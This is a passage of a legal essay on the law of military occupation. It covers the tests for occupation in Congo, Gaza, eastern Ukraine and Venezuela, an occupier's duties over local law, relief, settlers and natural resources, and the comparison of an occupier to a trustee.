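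Uganda was responsible for what its own soldiers did anywhere in Congo. Because the Court found that Uganda was the occupying power in Ituri, it was also responsible there for failing to prevent abuses by others, including rebels acting on their own account. Ventura records in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* that the Court eventually ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million in five yearly instalments ending in September 2026.

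The ICRC's experts unanimously rejected the Court's test, under which an army becomes an occupier only by governing. An army could then escape an occupier's duties by refusing to govern, and the population would have nobody to keep order or supply food. It could also leave the work to an obedient local government. One expert pointed to Denmark in the Second World War, where Germany had overwhelming military power but for years let the Danish government run the country. He argued that under the Court's test, Germany could not be said to have occupied Denmark.

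An "ability" test is harder to apply, as one expert objected, because observers have to judge what an army could have done. Another replied that observers can look for successful challenges to the army's authority. The ability test still seems better because it removes the incentive to neglect the population. The UK's military manual also adopts it, requiring only that the occupier be in a position to substitute its authority for that of the former government.

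The Danish example also bears on whether an occupier can share power. Meier reads the Hostages case as requiring exclusive authority. Most of the ICRC's experts thought that a local government could keep working under an occupier, as long as the occupier allowed it to and had the final say. If the local government keeps working because the foreign army cannot displace it, control is still contested and there is no occupation.

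### Gaza after the withdrawal of 2005

Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 but kept many powers over the territory. Pearce's *A Binary in Crisis* lists control of the air and sea, the border crossings, customs duties and the population registry, as well as a no-go zone along the border and a veto over large building projects. Israel had no permanent garrison or administration inside Gaza, so it was unclear whether the territory was still occupied under the ordinary test. If the occupation had ended, Israel kept these powers without an occupier's duties.

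In its 2024 advisory opinion, the ICJ held that occupation depends on whether the occupier's authority has been established and can still be exercised, and that its troops need not be present at all times. An occupier that withdraws keeps obligations to the extent that it can and does still exercise elements of authority in place of the local government. The Court found that Israel's obligations in Gaza had remained "commensurate with the degree of its effective control". It repeated this finding in a 2025 opinion, basing it on the controls that Israel had exercised before 7 October 2023.

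Kolb thinks the Court has created two kinds of occupation. Under the older kind, which he calls "Hague occupation", an army is present in the territory, controls it, and owes all of an occupier's duties. Under the newer "Geneva occupation", a state controls particular activities and owes only the duties connected with them. For example, a state that controls Gaza's crossings may have to let food through, but it cannot be expected to police a town it has left.

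This approach fits the facts of Gaza better than a choice between all the duties and none, but it is less certain. The Court did not say which elements of authority count or which duties can shrink, a gap criticised in an article in Völkerrechtsblog's *Filling in the Blanks* (2025). Judge Gómez-Robledo criticised the Court in 2025 for not stating outright that Gaza was under full occupation.

Kolb concludes that occupation law no longer requires troops on the ground. His conclusion goes further than the passage he quotes, which concerns a power that had "previously established its authority" and then withdrew. Some of the ICRC's experts had already suggested that troops are necessary to begin an occupation but perhaps not to continue one. The Court's reasoning does not clearly cover a state that controls another's borders or money but has never held its territory.

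### Occupation by proxy

A state may also hold foreign territory through local forces. For this to count as occupation, the local force must have effective control of the territory, as Article 42 requires, and the foreign state must have enough control over the local force. Courts disagree about how much is enough, and one of the competing standards is also called effective control.

The ICJ set out that standard in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about US support for the Contra rebels. For a state to be responsible for a group's abuses, it must have directed or enforced the operations in which the group committed them. Money, weapons and training are not enough. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the looser standard of *overall control* in the *Tadić* case (1999). Under this standard, a state must equip or finance the group and help plan its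 military activity in general, but it does not have to order particular acts.

Suppose Upland arms a militia that has seized Lowland's coastal province, and Upland's officers help plan the militia's campaigns. Upland probably has overall control of the militia. If the militia then drives out the people of a fishing village, the stricter standard would require evidence that Upland directed the expulsion.

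In 2007 the ICJ refused to use overall control to decide whether a state is responsible for a group's acts, but accepted that it might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international. The ICRC also uses it for occupation. Two leading authorities on occupation, Eyal Benvenisti and Yoram Dinstein, prefer the stricter standard, according to Just Security's *Russia's "Occupation by Proxy" of Eastern Ukraine* (2022). Overall control is more suitable for occupation. A sponsor that has put a militia in charge of a province rarely needs to direct its daily decisions, so the stricter standard would let the sponsor escape an occupier's duties.

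Eastern Ukraine is the most studied recent case. From 2014 until February 2022, separatists ran the self-declared republics of Donetsk and Luhansk while Russia denied any involvement. Just Security's article concludes that Russia had become an occupier by proxy. It cites reports that Russian officers were deeply embedded in the separatists' chain of command and that Moscow had firm control of the local leaders by spring 2019. It also infers Russian direction from the separatists' mobilisation orders in February 2022, which is weaker evidence. In the early years, Moscow had struggled to control local leaders, who were feuding with and murdering one another, so it is unclear when the occupation began.

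After its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia held the area openly with its own army and later claimed to have annexed it, but it also continued to rule indirectly. New Lines Institute (2026) still counts puppet administrations and sham referendums among Russia's main tools in the occupied parts of Ukraine.

In eastern Congo, the armed group M23 captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. UN experts have reported that Rwanda's army fights alongside M23 and directs its operations, which Rwanda denies. If the experts are right, there is a strong case that Rwanda occupies the area by proxy. The ICJ rejected a similar claim against Uganda in 2005 for lack of evidence, which shows how much such claims depend on evidence of a sponsor's dealings with the armed groups it backs.

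Even after lawyers have identified the occupier, it may be hard to say who should carry out its duties. Marco Sassòli, in the Lieber Institute's *Application of IHL by and to Proxies* (2022), points out that the Fourth Geneva Convention provides for an occupier to try certain offences in its own military courts. Russia could not have set up such courts in Donetsk without admitting that it was there. He suggests letting the proxy's courts try these offences, but worries that rules will not protect anyone if they are impossible to follow.

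In *Indirect Occupation and Direct Harm* (2026), Niyo proposes that aid agencies ask the foreign state to reopen an airport or a border, and ask the armed group to stop abuses in its jails. The state keeps full legal responsibility for both. This is sensible advice, although outsiders often cannot tell whether the state or the group controls a given decision.

### Venezuela after 3 January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked targets in Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and flew them to New York to face criminal charges. Venezuelan officials said at least 80 people died. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela until it could arrange a proper transition. But the American troops left, and Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

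Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that Washington would run policy towards Venezuela, not the country itself. CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management* (2026) describes American demands for action against organised crime, access to oil for US companies, and distance from Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, along with an offer to tolerate the existing regime while Caracas complied. Trump and Rubio also warned that if the new government disobeyed, it would face military force and its leaders might share Maduro's fate.

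In January, *The U.S. Plan for Venezuela Has a Precedent. It’s Not Good* (Stuenkel and Feinberg, 2026) reported that the US administration planned to sell Venezuela's oil and control the proceeds without sending troops or administrators. Oil provides most of the Venezuelan state's income, so whoever controls the proceeds has great influence over its budget. By June, according to *Venezuela Under US Occupation* (Wilson, 2026), an openly partisan article, companies were paying royalties into US-run accounts, and Rubio had said that Caracas must submit a "budget request" to use the money.

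On the first element, foreign forces were present without consent on 3 January, but a raid that ends within hours does not establish authority over territory. The warships and aircraft that could return do not establish it by themselves either. In January, Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* considered an occupation unlikely for this reason and because Rodríguez had taken office.

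The second element is also missing, or at least incomplete. Rodríguez's government kept its army, police and courts. Soon after the raid, an emergency order required the police to arrest anyone who had supported the raid, a sign that the government could still act. It has lost much of its freedom over oil and foreign policy, but Article 42 concerns a government that cannot function because foreign troops are present, and the pressure on Caracas comes from threats and control of its money.

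Washington can block an oil shipment or withhold revenue, but it would have to send an army to police Venezuela's cities or run its courts in the regime's place. CSIS suggests that the administration left the regime in power because removing it would have required a ground invasion. The 1989 invasion of Panama, a much smaller country, took nearly 26,000 troops.

The case for calling this an occupation relies mainly on the purpose of the law. Acuña (2026) argues in *The US May Not Have Troops on the Ground* that Venezuela's government is occupied even if its territory is not. Elías Jaua, vice-president under Hugo Chávez, told an interviewer in September that an occupying power was administering the country (Salgado, *Venezuela*). A state that can take over another's main source of income and dictate its policies has much of what an occupier wants without any of an occupier's duties. Germany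 also ruled Denmark through the existing government, which seems to support this argument, but Germany had an army there and could have replaced that government at any time, as it eventually did.

Under the theory of proxy occupation, the United States could also count as occupying Venezuela if it had overall control of Rodríguez's government and that government controlled the country. But the usual proxy is a rebel group or a breakaway authority, and the three-part definition in Just Security's article on Ukraine expressly excludes a territory's legitimate government. *Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, 2026) examines whether a foreign power can occupy a country by gaining control of a previously legitimate government.

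There is no good reason in principle to rule out occupation through an existing government, since an invader could otherwise avoid the law by capturing a government instead of creating one. In Venezuela's case, control is hard to establish. After she was sworn in, Rodríguez called Maduro the country's only president and demanded his release. She has since given way on a great deal, but a government can submit to threats and still decide for itself how to respond. Help in planning military operations is also part of the overall control test, and oil licences and frozen accounts are not evidence of such help.

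In November 2026, the World Socialist Web Site's *US military launches new strikes on Venezuelan soil* (2026) reported that a drone strike in the state of Apure had killed at least 23 people and relied on US intelligence and drones. It also reported that the State Department was seeking an agreement to station US troops in Venezuela. The outlet is strongly hostile to US policy, so its account needs confirmation. If the account is accurate, the strike may be evidence of joint military planning, though independent governments also fight together and share intelligence.

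A troop agreement would change the argument about consent. Common Dreams' *Coercion Disguised as Consent* (2026) argues that Venezuela's cooperation is already void because the United States obtained it by force and threats. Some of its evidence is poor, such as an unauthenticated leaked recording of an ultimatum. But the public threats after the raid, which Just Security judged unlawful under the Charter, were serious enough to void any agreement Rodríguez signed because of them. Troops sent under such an agreement would be in Venezuela without valid consent, but their presence would amount to occupation only if they could override her government. Without troops in the country, American pressure is not occupation, even if her consent is invalid.

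On the reasonably well-established facts, then, the United States does not occupy Venezuela. This does not make its conduct lawful. Just Security's analysts concluded that the raid clearly breached the UN Charter and started an international armed conflict, which gave Flores and others the protection of the Geneva Conventions. Calling the United States an occupier could also harm Venezuelans, because the law allows an occupier to detain civilians for security reasons.

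### Obedience without occupation

States have long governed other countries by controlling their income. In 1905 the United States took charge of the Dominican Republic's customs houses, the state's main source of revenue, and left the local government in office. Stuenkel and Feinberg describe similar arrangements in several other countries of the region. When unrest returned in 1916, US troops occupied the Dominican Republic and stayed until 1924. Under Article 42, the United States became an occupier only in 1916, although it had controlled the republic's finances for eleven years.

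International law also restricts some forms of pressure short of occupation. The rule against intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters such as its political system or natural resources. The Vienna Convention also has a rule against treaties imposed by force. During negotiations in the 1960s, a group of mainly developing countries tried to extend that rule to economic pressure, but the conference adopted only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A government that gives in because it depends on another state for money, fuel or, in future, AI systems may therefore have given valid consent.

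These rules can require a powerful state to stop what it is doing, but unlike occupation law, they do not specify what it owes the population while the pressure lasts. If Upland's army held Lowland's capital and the hospitals ran short of medicine, occupation law would require Upland to supply them as far as it could. But if Upland instead kept Lowland's export earnings in its own banks and released them only when Lowland's president obeyed, occupation law would not require it to buy any medicine.

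## What an occupying power may and may not do

Two treaties contain most of the rules on how an occupying power may govern. The regulations annexed to Hague Convention IV (1907) cover occupation in Articles 42 to 56, and the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) adds Articles 47 to 78.

As Dinstein points out in *The International Law of Belligerent Occupation*, the Hague rules mainly protect property. They protect life and liberty only in general terms. The German occupation of Europe showed that those terms did little to restrain a murderous occupier, so governments wrote detailed protections for civilians into the Geneva Convention. They also kept the Hague rules, which the Convention supplements under Article 154. Courts now treat the Hague rules as customary law, which binds even states that never signed them, and every state has joined the Geneva Conventions. Article 6 limits how long some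 of the Convention's duties last.

### Local law and local officials

Under Hague Article 43, an occupier must do what it can to restore and maintain public order and safety. It must also respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented", which is the treaty form of the conservationist principle. According to Ferraro, the ICRC's experts agreed that Article 43 requires an occupier to try to keep order but not to succeed, so one that polices a city properly complies even if crime continues.

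In Lowland's coastal province, a shopkeeper would therefore keep paying Lowland's taxes and could sue a supplier in the same court as before the war. Hague Article 48 lets Upland collect those taxes, but if it does, it must follow the existing rules as far as possible and pay for the province's administration as Lowland did. Article 49 allows extra levies only for the needs of the army or the administration of the territory. Article 50 forbids Upland from fining a whole town for what a few residents did.

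Under Geneva Article 54, Upland may not alter the status of judges and officials or punish those who refuse on grounds of conscience to serve under it. It may still dismiss officials, so a tax inspector who refuses on those grounds could lose his job but could not be imprisoned for refusing.

Article 64 of the Fourth Geneva Convention keeps the local criminal law in force. The occupier may suspend or repeal a criminal law that threatens its security or obstructs the Convention, and it may issue its own rules for certain purposes. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Occupied Territory* lists the safeguards on this power. New criminal rules take effect only after publication and never apply to past acts. The occupier may try people who break them in its own military courts, provided the courts are non-political and sit in the occupied territory. It may not prosecute anyone for opinions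 expressed before the occupation.

### How Article 43 came to permit new laws

Read literally, "unless absolutely prevented" leaves almost no room for legislation, because an army can respect almost any law. The drafting history supports a looser reading. Under the Brussels text of 1874, on which the Hague rules built, an occupier was to keep the peacetime laws and change them only if necessary. The delegates of 1899 merged that article with the one on public order and chose the stronger phrase, but most lawyers have continued to read the phrase as a test of necessity.

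The authoritative French text has *l'ordre et la vie publics* (public order and civil life) where the English version has "public order and safety". Some of the experts in Ferraro argued that civil life includes everyday transactions. An occupier responsible for civil life in this sense will eventually have to regulate something that the laws from before the occupation do not cover.

The second paragraph of Article 64 of the Geneva Convention explicitly allows an occupier to impose provisions that are "essential" for it to meet its obligations under the Convention, maintain orderly government and protect its own forces and property. The experts read this paragraph as explaining what necessity means in Article 43 of the Hague Regulations. Lawyers derive three grounds for new legislation from the two articles together.

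*Security* has the firmest basis in the text. Upland could ban private firearms in the province or suspend Lowland's law conscripting young men.

*The population's needs* can justify measures such as bread rationing, compulsory vaccination during an epidemic or, in a long occupation, new traffic laws. One of the experts thought "absolutely prevented" should not be limited to the occupier's military interests, because on a modern reading the inhabitants' welfare can also require a change in the law.

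The *occupier's treaty duties* can justify legislation when local law prevents it from meeting an international obligation. If a Lowland statute barred an ethnic minority from public hospitals, Upland could not obey it and also provide the medical care that the Convention requires. It is less certain whether human rights treaties justify legislation in the same way. During the negotiations of the 1940s, Mexico proposed letting occupiers repeal local laws that violated human rights, but the other delegations rejected the idea. One of the ICRC's experts attributed the rejection to the undeveloped state of human rights law at the time, and argued that an occupier today is "absolutely prevented" from applying local laws that violate human rights. Other experts worried that a duty to fulfil every human right would give an occupier powers it does not have under occupation law. They wanted any change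 to be absolutely necessary and as close as possible to local traditions. That seems right, since almost any political programme can be presented as fulfilling some right.

The population's needs are the easiest ground to abuse, because the occupier decides what the population needs. As a practical check, Dinstein has proposed asking whether the occupier has a similar law at home. If Upland requires seat belts in its own cities, its order requiring them in the province probably reflects a real concern for safety. This test catches laws that an occupier would never impose on its own citizens, but it works badly against creeping annexation, where the occupier copies its own statutes into the territory one by one.

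An occupier can also help create the necessity it relies on to justify a measure. In 1983 Israel's Supreme Court upheld a new value-added tax in the West Bank and Gaza, partly because open borders had tied their economies to Israel's, which had the same tax. The tax may have made economic sense, but Israel had opened the borders itself.

A law's duration is a better sign of whether it goes too far. A cap on bread prices can lapse when the occupier leaves, but a law that sells the port or rewrites foreign ownership rules takes a decision away from the returning government. Critics made this objection to the coalition's economic decrees in Iraq. For a similar reason, most of the experts doubted that an occupier can sign treaties on behalf of the occupied state, which would still be bound by them after the troops left. A few thought an occupier could sign agreements in its own name if it needed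 them to run the territory.

### Allegiance and expulsion

An occupier may not make inhabitants swear allegiance to it (Hague Article 45), force them to give information about their own side's army (Hague Article 44), or compel them to serve in its armed forces (Geneva Article 51). Russia's pressure on people in occupied Ukraine to take Russian passports conflicts with the principle behind these rules, even when officials don't order anyone to apply.

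Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits forcible transfers within occupied territory and deportations from it, whatever the motive. According to the ICRC's *Complying with IHL in large-scale conflicts* (2026), the ban applies even in a very short occupation and during the invasion. The occupier may evacuate an area if the population's security or imperative military reasons demand it. It must then provide proper accommodation as far as it can, and bring people home once fighting in the area has ceased.

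A transfer can be forcible even if soldiers use no physical force. The International Court of Justice (2025) repeated in its October opinion that the ban on forcible transfer covers cases in which people have no choice but to leave, for instance because someone has made their living conditions intolerable. *No Order to Leave* (Houary, 2026) applies this to the West Bank village of Jalud, where two Palestinian households left in July 2026 after settlers took over a neighbouring house and damage to infrastructure affected their water and electricity. By then, the UN had linked settler attacks and related restrictions to the displacement of more than 2,300 Palestinians that year.

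Such a departure can be forcible even if it is not Israel's act. Houary argues that Israel is responsible for the transfer if its own violation, such as a failure to protect the residents, helped cause their departure. Israel's government attributes the violence to a small group of unruly youths, and the authorities have removed some violent settlers and dismantled some outposts. Those steps count in Israel's favour, but whether they protected residents adequately depends on what the police and army did when particular families asked for help.

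### Rights that no local deal can remove

An occupier might try to escape these duties by changing the territory's legal status. Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, people in occupied territory keep the Convention's benefits even if the occupier changes the local institutions, reaches an agreement with the local authorities or annexes the land.

The article is based on the assumption that local leaders under occupation have little bargaining power. If Upland persuaded a frightened provincial council to accept the deportation of a hostile village, the deportation would still be unlawful. Upland and the council could validly agree that local police should patrol the streets, but Upland would still have to step in if public order collapsed.

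The Oslo Accords of the 1990s, in which Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization divided powers over the West Bank and Gaza, are the main modern test of the rule that an agreement cannot reduce an occupier's obligations. *Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025), by the Palestinian rights group Al-Haq, notes that the ICJ held in 2024 that the Accords cannot reduce Israel's. The Palestinian negotiators had a better claim to represent their people than a council appointed by the occupier would have, but the Court was still right to apply the rule to the Accords, because any agreement with an occupying army is suspect, whoever signs it.

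### Subsidised settlers in Russian-held Ukraine

The sixth paragraph of Article 49 forbids an occupier to "deport or transfer" parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies. The ban is meant to stop the occupier from changing who lives there. In 2026 Russia's policy in occupied Ukraine raised the question of whether the ban covers people who move because a government has made it attractive to do so.

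In *Beyond Forcible Relocation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Veronika Vozniuk notes that Russia uses cheap mortgages, employment programmes and tax benefits, rather than force, to move its civilians into occupied territory. She compares this with two ICJ opinions on Israeli settlements, where the settlers had also moved by choice. In 2004 the Court held that Article 49's ban on transferring an occupier's civilians into occupied territory extends to measures the occupier takes to "organize or encourage" such transfers. In 2024 it found that both encouraging settlers to move and maintaining their presence breached the article. On this reading, the settlers' free choice does not excuse a state that gave them financial incentives to move.

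Israel has long defended a narrower reading, which covers only transfers that a government imposes on people, as Nazi Germany did in the 1940s. The wording gives this view some support. But the first paragraph of Article 49 prohibits "forcible" transfers and the sixth omits the word, which suggests that the drafters did not make force essential. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also makes it a war crime for an occupier to transfer its own civilians into occupied territory "directly or indirectly". The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the demographic effect is the same whether settlers come for a subsidy or under orders.

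Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, annexation does not deprive people in occupied territory of the Convention's protections. Russia therefore also could not rely on the argument that the regions it claimed to annex in 2022 are Russian and that people who move there are migrating within their own country.

Deciding which programmes count as encouraging settlement is harder. A special mortgage rate for families from Russia who buy flats in Mariupol plainly does, while a building grant for residents whose homes the war destroyed does not, though the same ministry may pay for both. Some Russians also come for ordinary wages without any help. Counting Russian passports does not measure settlement, because many of the holders are Ukrainians who have lived there all their lives. If Russia's subsidies bring in settlers, they breach Article 49 as the ICJ reads it, but proving the scale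 of the breach would require records of who received the money and where they had lived before.

### Food, medicine and relief

The Hague rules required an occupier to keep order but did not expressly require it to feed the population. Article 55 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires the occupier to ensure, to the fullest extent of its means, that the population has food and medical supplies, and says it should bring them in if local resources are inadequate. The occupier may requisition food for its own forces and administration only after taking account of civilian needs. Under Article 56, it must also maintain hospitals, public health and measures against epidemics, in cooperation with the local authorities.

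If these efforts leave any part of the population "inadequately supplied", Article 59 requires the occupier to accept relief from other states or impartial humanitarian organisations and help it to arrive. Under Article 60, accepting relief does not release the occupier from its own duty. If Upland could supply only half the flour that the province needed, it would have to let foreign aid ships into the port and keep supplying its half.

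The occupier may inspect relief cargoes and set delivery routes. Globale Verantwortung, an Austrian association of aid groups, warns that arbitrarily refusing, delaying or obstructing relief goes beyond these technical restrictions and may be a war crime. It also raises the case of an occupier that insists on distributing all the aid through its own army, which may exceed what the rules allow.

### The October 2025 opinion on Gaza

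The ICJ's opinion of 22 October 2025 centred on these rules. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The laws forbade Israeli authorities from contacting the agency and banned it from what Israel regards as its sovereign territory, including East Jerusalem. From 2 March to 18 May 2025, Israel also let no aid into Gaza, saying that Hamas was stealing supplies to pay for its war.

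The International Court of Justice found that Israel's control of Gaza had increased significantly since October 2023, and that its duties as an occupier had increased accordingly. Continued fighting could affect how Israel carried out some duties, but it did not suspend the law of occupation.

Israel relied heavily on its security. The Court answered that security is not "a free-standing exception" to humanitarian law, so an occupier needs a specific rule that permits the restriction it wants. Article 63, for example, allows temporary and exceptional limits on relief societies for urgent security reasons, but no rule allows an occupier to suspend all humanitarian work in a territory. This part of the reasoning is persuasive because the governments that wrote the Convention had already weighed an occupier's security against the population's needs, and a general exception would let the occupier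 weigh them again in its own favour.

The Court then considered whether the people of Gaza were inadequately supplied. International monitors had reported in May 2025 that half a million people faced starvation, and in August that part of the territory was in famine. Israel called the monitors' methods flawed and said that the aid entering since late May far exceeded immediate civilian needs. The Court accepted the reports and held that Israel's duty to agree to relief was unconditional.

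The remaining dispute was about UNRWA. Israel alleged that at least 1,462 of the agency's employees, nearly 12 per cent, belonged to Hamas or other armed factions, and that it was therefore not the impartial organisation that Article 59 requires. The Court took impartiality to mean distributing aid without discrimination, and held that neither an organisation's own claims nor the occupier's opinion can settle whether it does so. A UN inquiry into 19 employees had led to nine dismissals for possible involvement in the attacks of 7 October. The Court found this insufficient to discredit an agency with more than 17,000 staff in the territory, and found that Israel had not substantiated its wider claims.

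An occupier may normally choose which organisations to work with, but together they must supply enough relief. The Court found that nobody could replace UNRWA at short notice, and that Israel had no replacement system running for about ten weeks. It concluded that Israel had to agree to and facilitate UN relief, including UNRWA's. The judges were unanimous that Israel must ensure the population has the essentials of daily life, and voted ten to one that it must facilitate relief.

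The Court's findings on UNRWA's staff are the most open to challenge, because it relied on written material and Israel complained that the UN's inquiries had been too narrow. But Israel would have broken Article 59 during those ten weeks even if every allegation were true, because it also excluded every other supplier. The Court itself did not declare a breach, because the General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were. Advisory opinions are not binding, and The Wire reported that Israel rejected this one and still refused to cooperate with UNRWA.

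### Taking the yield of an oilfield

What an occupier may do with property depends on what the property is and who owns it. Hague Article 46 forbids the confiscation of private property, and Article 52 allows requisitions only for the needs of the occupying army, with payment as soon as possible. Article 53 lets the army seize the enemy state's cash and any movable state property it could use in military operations. Article 55 makes the occupier only an "administrator and usufructuary" of public buildings, land and forests, which means it may use them and take their yield but must preserve the property itself.

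This rule works well for an orchard but is harder to apply to oil, because every barrel pumped reduces the capital. Civil-law systems usually treat the output of a mine that was already open as its yield. By analogy, many lawyers think an occupier may keep pumping an existing oilfield at about its pre-war rate, although Article 55 does not mention any rate.

Suppose that the coastal province has a state-owned oilfield with 730 million recoverable barrels, and that Lowland pumped 100,000 barrels a day before the war. That is 36.5 million barrels a year, enough for 20 years. Upland occupies the province for five years and either keeps to the old rate or doubles it:

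| | Pre-war rate | Double the pre-war rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels pumped a year | 36.5 million | 73 million |
| Barrels pumped in five years | 182.5 million | 365 million |
| Barrels left for Lowland | 547.5 million | 365 million |
| Years of supply left at the pre-war rate | 15 | 10 |

At the old rate, Lowland gets back the field it would have had if its own engineers had stayed. If Upland doubles the rate, Lowland loses five more years of production, and Upland has used up capital it had a duty to preserve.

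The law also limits what Upland can do with the money. If a barrel sells for $60 and costs $20 to produce, the field earns $1.46 billion a year after costs. The province's schools, courts and clinics cost $1 billion, and local taxes bring in $300 million, so Upland may use $700 million of oil money to cover the rest. Many lawyers would also let it recover the reasonable cost of its army in the province, say $400 million, which would leave $360 million. An ordinary usufructuary could keep this surplus, but an occupier has to administer the territory for the benefit of the local population, as the International Court of Justice put it in 2025. Upland therefore may not use the surplus to cut taxes at home, and should spend it on the province or save it for the returning government.

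Article 53 covers oil already in Lowland's state-owned storage tanks, so the army may seize it if it could serve military operations. Oil in the ground is harder to classify as a military supply. In 1956 a Singapore court held that Dutch companies still owned the oil Japan had taken from their fields in Sumatra during the Second World War, because crude oil that an army had yet to extract and refine was not a munition of war.

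The United States and Israel disagreed in the 1970s over whether an occupier may open new oil wells. Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967 and was looking for more oil in the Gulf of Suez, including in an area where the American company Amoco had a concession from Egypt.

In a legal memorandum of October 1976, the US State Department classed oil in the ground as immovable state property under Article 55. It argued that a usufructuary may continue to work an open mine but may not start a new one, so Israel could not develop new fields or grant its own concessions. It also argued that an occupier could not use the oil for the general benefit of its home economy. The Department added that a country short of raw materials would have a reason to invade, and then to stay, if occupation gave it free access to its neighbour's resources.

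Israel's foreign ministry replied in August 1977 that Article 55 does not adopt any one country's usufruct rules. Some legal systems, including Roman law, let a usufructuary open new mines. On this view, an occupier must avoid wasteful or destructive extraction, but no rule limits it to the wells that existed when the occupation began.

Israel was right that the civil codes do not settle the question. The American argument about incentives is stronger because it rests on the purpose of occupation law rather than on a particular definition of usufruct. The ICJ's 2024 opinion also supports the American position, since it held that an occupier's use of natural resources must not exceed what the purposes of the occupation require. An absolute ban on new wells could still harm the population in a long occupation, for instance if the old wells ran dry and the province had no other fuel. An exception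 for the inhabitants' own needs would meet this concern, as long as someone other than the occupier checked where the oil went. Israel found oil in the Gulf of Suez and handed the field to Egypt in 1979 under their peace treaty.

An occupier's duty to prevent abuses by others also covers the theft of resources. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the ICJ applied this duty to looting by private actors in Ituri.

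### Three interests and the powers left to the occupier

The US military's law of war manual, which Dinstein quotes, describes occupation as a legal relationship between the occupier, the ousted sovereign and the inhabitants. Many of the rules make sense as compromises between their interests. The ban on selling state land protects the sovereign, the duty to supply food protects the inhabitants, and the power to suspend criminal laws hostile to it protects the occupier. The interests of the sovereign and the inhabitants can also conflict, for example when the inhabitants want to get rid of a law that the sovereign wants to keep.

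These compromises give the occupier considerable powers. Under Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, it may intern civilians without a criminal trial if it considers this necessary for imperative reasons of security. It may impose curfews, evacuate districts and try residents in its own military courts, which may pass death sentences in narrow circumstances. Under Article 51, it may make adults do certain work, such as running public utilities, but not work on military operations. It has no duty to hold elections or to consult the inhabitants before issuing orders.

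Most of these powers depend on words such as "necessary", "essential" and "as far as possible", and the occupier is the first to decide what they mean in a given case. Residents can dispute its judgement only if a court will hear them, and most occupied populations have had no such court. Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court against the military authorities, but the court belongs to the occupying state and has often accepted the army's account of what security requires.

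## The occupier as trustee

An occupier usually judges for itself what its powers allow, so lawyers have looked for a general standard to govern how it uses them. Many have compared the occupier to a trustee. Arai-Takahashi notes that later accounts of practice after Vattel described an invader as a "quasi-sovereign" or a "trustee". The comparison adds to the Hague and Geneva rules only if it is more than a figure of speech. An occupier that really is a trustee owes the residents a general duty of loyalty, even where no treaty article covers its conduct.

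### The elements of a trust

A trust, which developed in English law, gives one person control of property and another the benefit. Suppose a woman leaves a house to her brother in trust for her young daughter. The brother becomes the legal owner and can let the house, but he must use the rent for the girl. He owes her loyalty, so he must leave his own interests out of his decisions. He may not deal with himself, for example by becoming the tenant at a low rent. He must keep accounts, and a court can replace him or make him repay what he took. The trust ends when the girl reaches the age given in the will.

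English courts apply the ban on self-dealing strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could not have had the lease. If trustees could keep what their beneficiaries had been refused, they would have little reason to try to get it for them.

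Occupation law contains some of these elements:

| Element of a trust | Occupation law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power held for another | Present | The occupier governs but gains no title |
| A named beneficiary | Partial | It owes duties to both the ousted government and the residents |
| Loyalty | Partial | It must govern for the residents' benefit but may also protect itself |
| No self-dealing | Partial | It may not settle its own civilians or use up state land, but it may requisition goods for its army |
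| Accounts | Mostly missing | It must report certain acts but need not publish general accounts |
| A court that can remove the trustee | Missing | No court can replace an occupier |
| An end | Partial | Occupation is temporary, but no rule sets a date |

An ordinary trustee accepts the role from someone entitled to give it, but English courts also impose a trustee's duties on people who take charge of trust property without being appointed. An occupier can therefore be compared to a trustee even though it takes control by invading.

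John Alumbaugh, a US Army lawyer, proposes a different private-law model in *The Humanitarian Bailment of Foreign Possessed Territories*. He compares a foreign army to a bailee, someone who holds another person's goods for a time, as a garage holds a customer's car. Bailment expresses the duty to give the territory back, and Alumbaugh wanted a model that would also cover troops who enter a country by invitation. But a trust fits the residents of a province better, because they have claims of their own, whereas a garage owes its duties to the car's owner.

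An occupier's duty of loyalty is weaker than a trustee's. Nicolosi (2011), in *The Law of Military Occupation*, adopts a description of occupation as a balance between the occupier's security and the "presumed interests" of the population. Upland may intern a resident of the coastal province because it fears that he will blow up its fuel depot, but a private trustee could not lock up a beneficiary to protect the trustee's own property.

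In 1983, Israel's Supreme Court came close to imposing a trustee's duty of loyalty on the occupier, with an exception for security. A Palestinian teachers' housing cooperative had challenged a road plan in the West Bank. Justice Aharon Barak held that the military commander could consider the army's security and the welfare of the local population, but not Israel's own national, economic or social interests. The Court then accepted that the roads would serve the local population and let the plan go ahead.

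The treatment of public land in the West Bank is a clearer case of self-dealing. David Kretzmer, an Israeli constitutional lawyer, writes that an occupier must act as a trustee of public property. Israel's original military order let the commander take over government land to protect land registered to Jordan. After the Supreme Court refused to allow a settlement on private land seized for supposed military purposes, the government turned to what it called "state land". It also used the Ottoman land code to declare uncultivated land state property. According to Kretzmer, it took about 350,000 acres in this way, and Palestinians received 0.24 per cent of the state land it allocated for private use. A trustee who gave nearly all of a beneficiary's land to his own relatives would have no defence, even if he followed the registration rules.

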